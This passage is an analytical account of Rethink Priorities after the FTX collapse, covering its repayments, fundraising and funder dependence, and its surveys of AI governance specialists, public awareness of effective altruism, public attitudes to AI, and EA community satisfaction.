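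Repayment terms varied. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid back $26.8 million, everything it had received. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024 over a $1.5 million grant that had reached it through another charity. The estate had proposed that GiveWell and the other charity each repay half, less costs.

No clawback demand or settlement involving RP has come to light, but one may exist, because the estate had to make only its larger settlements public. New claims became unlikely in November 2024, when the two-year limit in US bankruptcy law expired, except against recipients whom the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline (Molly, 2024). Repaying the full $700,000 would have cost RP about a month's spending at the 2022 rate, and the loss of future grants probably mattered more.

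### Fundraising after the collapse

RP kept growing in 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023) expected to finish the year with 72 permanent staff, 14 more than in 2022, which is close to the moderate-growth scenario. It forecast revenue of $11.7 million and spending of $11.4 million, and again expected assets of about $10.3 million. This was enough for about 11 months, compared with 16 a year earlier, although the 2022 totals also included hosted projects. RP lowered its reserve target from 18 months to 12. Its growth scenarios for the following year were also more modest, at about 7.5% and 15%.

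Wildeford described 2023 as a hard year for fundraising, and on 21 November published an appeal, *Rethink Priorities needs your support. Here's what we'd do with it.* RP wanted at least $110,000 from donors giving less than $100,000 each, and had raised about $25,000 of it. The target was less than the full cost of employing one more researcher for a year, which RP put at about $174,000. RP's total shortfall for 2024 was several hundred thousand dollars.

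The appeal was mostly about what kind of work RP could do. Some of its best-known projects had depended on unrestricted money and individual donors. These sources had funded part of the Moral Weight Project and about half the cost of RP's survey of the EA community. Without more of this funding, RP expected to do more private work for clients, publish less and pursue fewer of its own ideas. It might also have to stop the community survey. RP could prepare finished but unpublished reports for release at a cost of $1,000 to $10,000 each.

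Wildeford attributed the difficulty partly to FTX, and admitted that RP had underestimated how much other funders' giving would fall at the same time. Open Philanthropy had separately announced that it would spend less on global health and wellbeing than planned. RP gave no figures separating these causes, so FTX's share of the shortfall is unknown.

RP still relied heavily on its largest client, almost certainly Open Philanthropy, which provided about 47% of its income in 2023. RP expected that share to be between 40% and 60% in 2024. When a reader asked whether RP's researchers were independent, Wildeford replied that its contracts gave clients no veto over what it published, and that some version of RP would survive even if it lost this client completely.

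Saulius, a former researcher, gave a less reassuring account. Saulius had emailed Open Philanthropy to say that wild animal welfare was not a very promising area for funding many researchers, and wrote that RP had mentioned this email when asking Saulius to resign. Marcus Davis denied that the email was the reason for the resignation, and Saulius later added that it was not the main reason. But Davis confirmed that RP wanted advance notice if a researcher planned to tell a main funder something that implied cutting a department's money. Saulius objected that researchers who wanted more funding for their area did not have to give such notice, so funders would get a distorted picture of what researchers thought. Habryka, who sometimes acted as a funder, agreed that the rule would discourage candour. RP answered that an organisation with about 70 people needs policies that would make no sense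 in one with seven. RP's size may justify coordinating what staff tell funders, but it does not remove the bias Saulius described.

RP continued to receive institutional support. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a further $2.1 million for RP's research programs and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, about what RP spent in a little over two months of 2023.

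## Surveys of AI governance specialists, the public and the EA community

RP's survey department spent most of 2022 helping other organisations in the movement. It completed 15 or more paid commissions and took on many unpaid requests, such as advising on survey design or analysing data it already held. According to kierangreig's year-in-review post, some of the commissions involved analysing organisations' private data on their own impact, comparing advertisements, and testing the wording of messages for particular events within 24 to 48 hours. The team also studied what experts and the public thought of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Much of this work was confidential, so outsiders can judge RP's survey work mainly by what it published.

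### AI governance specialists

In October and November 2022, RP's AI governance staff surveyed specialists in their field, a project Open Philanthropy had commissioned. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, explained that a lack of "strategic clarity" seemed to be holding the field back. RP invited 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied.

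An "intermediate goal" is more specific than a broad aim such as reducing the risk of an AI accident, but less specific than a particular intervention. One of RP's examples from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 such goals in AI governance, and could suggest others. They described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get good outcomes that last. They also estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive.

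The public post included the survey questions but none of the answers. Readers had to request access to a folder with a summary of the results, and RP expected them to follow its policy on sharing the contents. In March 2023 a reader asked why the findings weren't in the post, and another replied that a section of the report explained this. In July, Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA, reported approving every request, usually within a day, and said the folder was now open to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy still applied. Aird had opened it partly after reassessing the risks and benefits, and partly because the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users.

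A 47% response rate is fairly good for a survey of specialists, but RP chose whom to invite. People who work on longtermist AI governance often entered the field because they think AI is dangerous, so their estimates of the risk would be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Some respondents probably also worked on one or more of the 53 goals, so they were telling a major funder what they thought of their own kind of work. These biases matter less for the survey's more modest aims, which included showing funders and researchers a wider range of options.

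### How many Americans had heard of effective altruism

In April 2022, RP asked 6,130 US adults whether they had heard of effective altruism. It recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Awareness was hard to measure because people often claim to know a term when they are unsure, and many can guess what "effective altruism" means from the two words.

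RP's post *How many people have heard of effective altruism* describes how the team tried to deal with this. They listed the term among 19 unrelated ones so that respondents would not know what the survey was about. Anyone who ticked it then had to rate their understanding of it, explain it in their own words and say where they had come across it. Researchers judged the explanations by two standards. The "stringent" standard required an explanation so specific that someone new to the idea was very unlikely to have written it. The "permissive" standard also accepted vaguer answers that probably showed familiarity. Near the end, respondents saw a list of invented people, and RP excluded the roughly 5% who claimed to have heard of any of them.

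RP estimated that 6.7% of US adults had heard of effective altruism by the permissive standard and 2.6% by the stringent one. Both figures are probably too high. The list of terms included "gastronomic realism", which hardly anyone would have encountered, yet about 3% of the whole sample ticked it, as did 10% of those who had met the stringent standard for effective altruism. RP suspected that some people had looked up effective altruism before explaining it. Excluding everyone who ticked "gastronomic realism" would lower both estimates by roughly a tenth.

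Later polls gave lower figures. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* estimated that in October 2023 about 16% of adults would claim to know the term, but only 3% would pass the checks and about 1% the stricter ones. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* estimated that 12% would claim to know it and 1–2% were genuinely aware of it, or about 1% by the stricter standard. Additional checks may explain much of the decline, since RP had said after the 2022 study that it would probably add more.

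The differences between groups are more useful than the exact totals because they bear on how the movement recruits. By the permissive standard, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree had heard of effective altruism, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. People aged 18 to 24 were somewhat less likely to know of it than those aged 25 to 44, so the movement's mostly young membership can't simply be a result of more young people hearing about it. Men were more likely than women to have heard of it, and RP calculated that this gap alone could produce a movement that was 60% male, compared with the actual figure of about 70%.

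In comments on a later report, Rethink Priorities said its surveys showed no large rise in awareness of effective altruism after the FTX collapse, and that most people who knew of the movement were still mildly positive about it. Those who had also heard of FTX seemed to have become less favourable. Some of this evidence came from private commissions, and RP did not know whether it could publish the details.

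### EA Pulse

In September 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA* set out plans for a large monthly poll of the US public. The poll would repeat some questions to track changes in attitudes to effective altruism, longtermism and particular causes. Organisations could add their own questions, for example to test a message or measure support for a policy. A grant from the FTX Future Fund was to pay for the poll.

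The fund closed before the poll began. A year later, Moss and Jamie E (2023), in *Re-announcing Pulse*, reported that RP had found other funding for one year and would poll quarterly instead. They noted the irony that Pulse had missed the FTX crisis, when it would have been especially useful, because RP had lost FTX's money. Pulse had also missed the rise in public interest in AI, although RP had some data from pre-tests. RP ran a separate AI poll of 2,444 US adults in April 2023, which later served as a baseline. According to RP, the first wave of Pulse ran between July and September 2024, with 4,890 respondents. The second ran between February and April 2025.

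That second wave surveyed about 5,600 adults. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) found that 56% worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all, while 29% worried "a fair amount". Worry had risen since April 2023. RP estimated that 59% of adults would report more worry than they would have then, where 50% would mean no overall change. The equivalent figure for change since the first wave was only 51%.

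About half of the respondents also rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). Some saw a statement about ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy, and others saw a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative dangers.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Ethical problems such as bias and privacy are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
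| Ethical problems matter more than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should speed up to gain the benefits | −0.3 |

People who agreed that AI was dangerous also tended to agree that ethical problems mattered more than speculative harms. Jamie E and Moss took this to mean that the public worries about both kinds of risk and, unlike some campaigners, doesn't see them as competing concerns. It may also mean that respondents reacted to the general tone of a statement and paid less attention to the comparison in it. People can agree that AI is dangerous without thinking about it much in daily life, which would explain why the statements won broad support while most respondents worried little. Jamie E and Moss expected worry to change with visible developments in AI, so figures from early 2025 may no longer hold.

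### The EA community after the collapse

The EA Survey is RP's recurring survey of people involved in effective altruism. The 2022 edition was already running when FTX collapsed, and 3,567 people completed it. In December, RP and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, added questions about the crisis. CEA said that combining the two surveys would save respondents time, raise the response rate and let researchers compare the answers with demographic data. People who had already taken the main survey could answer the new questions in a separate form. In total, 1,312 people completed the FTX section, 300 of them through that form.

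In Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, respondents rated their current satisfaction with the EA community and recalled their satisfaction at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points on a ten-point scale, and the median fell from 8 to 7. The survey also asked what concerns the crisis had raised. "Meta organisations" are groups that support the movement or fund its work, such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

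| The crisis raised concerns about | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Meta organisations | 58% |
| The community and its norms | 55% |
| Leaders of meta organisations | 48% |
| The movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |

Among respondents, 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. Even so, 47% thought the community had responded well so far, while 21% disagreed. On whether the community should look "very different" as a result, 39% agreed and 42% disagreed. One reader had complained when the survey launched that such strong wording made it hard to express a moderate view, so some of those who disagreed may have wanted smaller changes.

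People who prioritised longtermist causes were less concerned on every question than those who favoured causes such as global poverty. The most involved members worried more about organisations and their leaders, but less about the principles. This may be because they knew the organisations better and were more committed to the ideas.

RP had a stake in what it was studying. It had lost an important funder and had to delay Pulse while it looked for other money. Respondents rated the trustworthiness of three organisations, two of which were RP's partner in the survey, CEA, and its main client, Open Philanthropy. Staff at both RP and CEA could see the raw data. The report calls several results "reassuring", which a more distant researcher might not have done, but it also includes unwelcome findings, such as that respondents trusted CEA less than the other two organisations.

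### Did FTX cause the fall in satisfaction?

The 0.54-point fall relies on respondents' memories. In a follow-up a year later, RP asked people how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Those it could match to their 2022 answers recalled an average of 6.9 but had given 7.4 at the time, an error about as large as the fall. The December respondents should have been more accurate, because they had to think back only one or two months. RP also suggested that the later group might have been remembering a low point after more details had emerged.

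The main survey avoids the memory problem because some people answered it before the collapse and others after. Average satisfaction also fell between the two groups, but more engaged members tend to respond early and are more satisfied, so the average could have dropped without any crisis. RP therefore analyzed each level of engagement separately and found a decline in every group.

Self-selection is harder to deal with, because angry members might have been keener to answer, or might have left the movement and never seen the survey. About 80% of those offered the FTX questions answered them, close to the 83% who had agreed to earlier optional questions. This suggests that the topic did not put many people off, but the figures exclude those who never opened the survey.

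A colleague at RP proposed a more cautious summary, that the crisis "was associated with, and may have caused" lower satisfaction, after noticing that the graph seemed to slope down slightly even before the collapse. Willem Sleegers, a co-author, replied in the comments that this was mostly because the statistical model smoothed the later drop backwards, and that answers from before 9 November showed no such trend. Sleegers was more concerned about engagement and about dissatisfied people joining the survey late, and accepted that the survey's design could not easily settle questions of cause. But Sleegers still thought it fair to conclude that the crisis had lowered satisfaction, because respondents had also reported lost trust and concerns that they themselves linked to FTX. This is persuasive evidence that the crisis lowered satisfaction, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

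The averages over several years point to a modest fall.

| When people answered | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2022, after the collapse | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

The 2022 average for satisfaction mixes answers from before and after FTX's collapse, so comparing it with 2020 hides most of the change. After adjusting for engagement, RP found that satisfaction was slightly higher before the collapse than in 2020 and fell below the 2020 level afterwards.

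RP's follow-up report gave the late-2022 average as 6.99, slightly higher than the figure in the table, so the further fall to 6.77 was 0.22 points. Only 398 people took the follow-up survey. Many came through links on the EA Forum and were less satisfied than those RP had emailed, so recruitment may explain part of the decline. But satisfaction also fell among people who answered both times, by about 0.4 points, with a wide margin of error. A reader of the report thought 6.77 was a poor score for a community that people had chosen to join.

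By then, 13% of those who gave reasons for being dissatisfied named FTX as a very important one, fewer than named the movement's choice of causes (22%) or its leadership (20%). The most recent average satisfaction score, 7.11 in the 2024 EA Survey, did not differ significantly from those of 2020 and 2022, but people who had left the movement in the meantime were unlikely to have answered.
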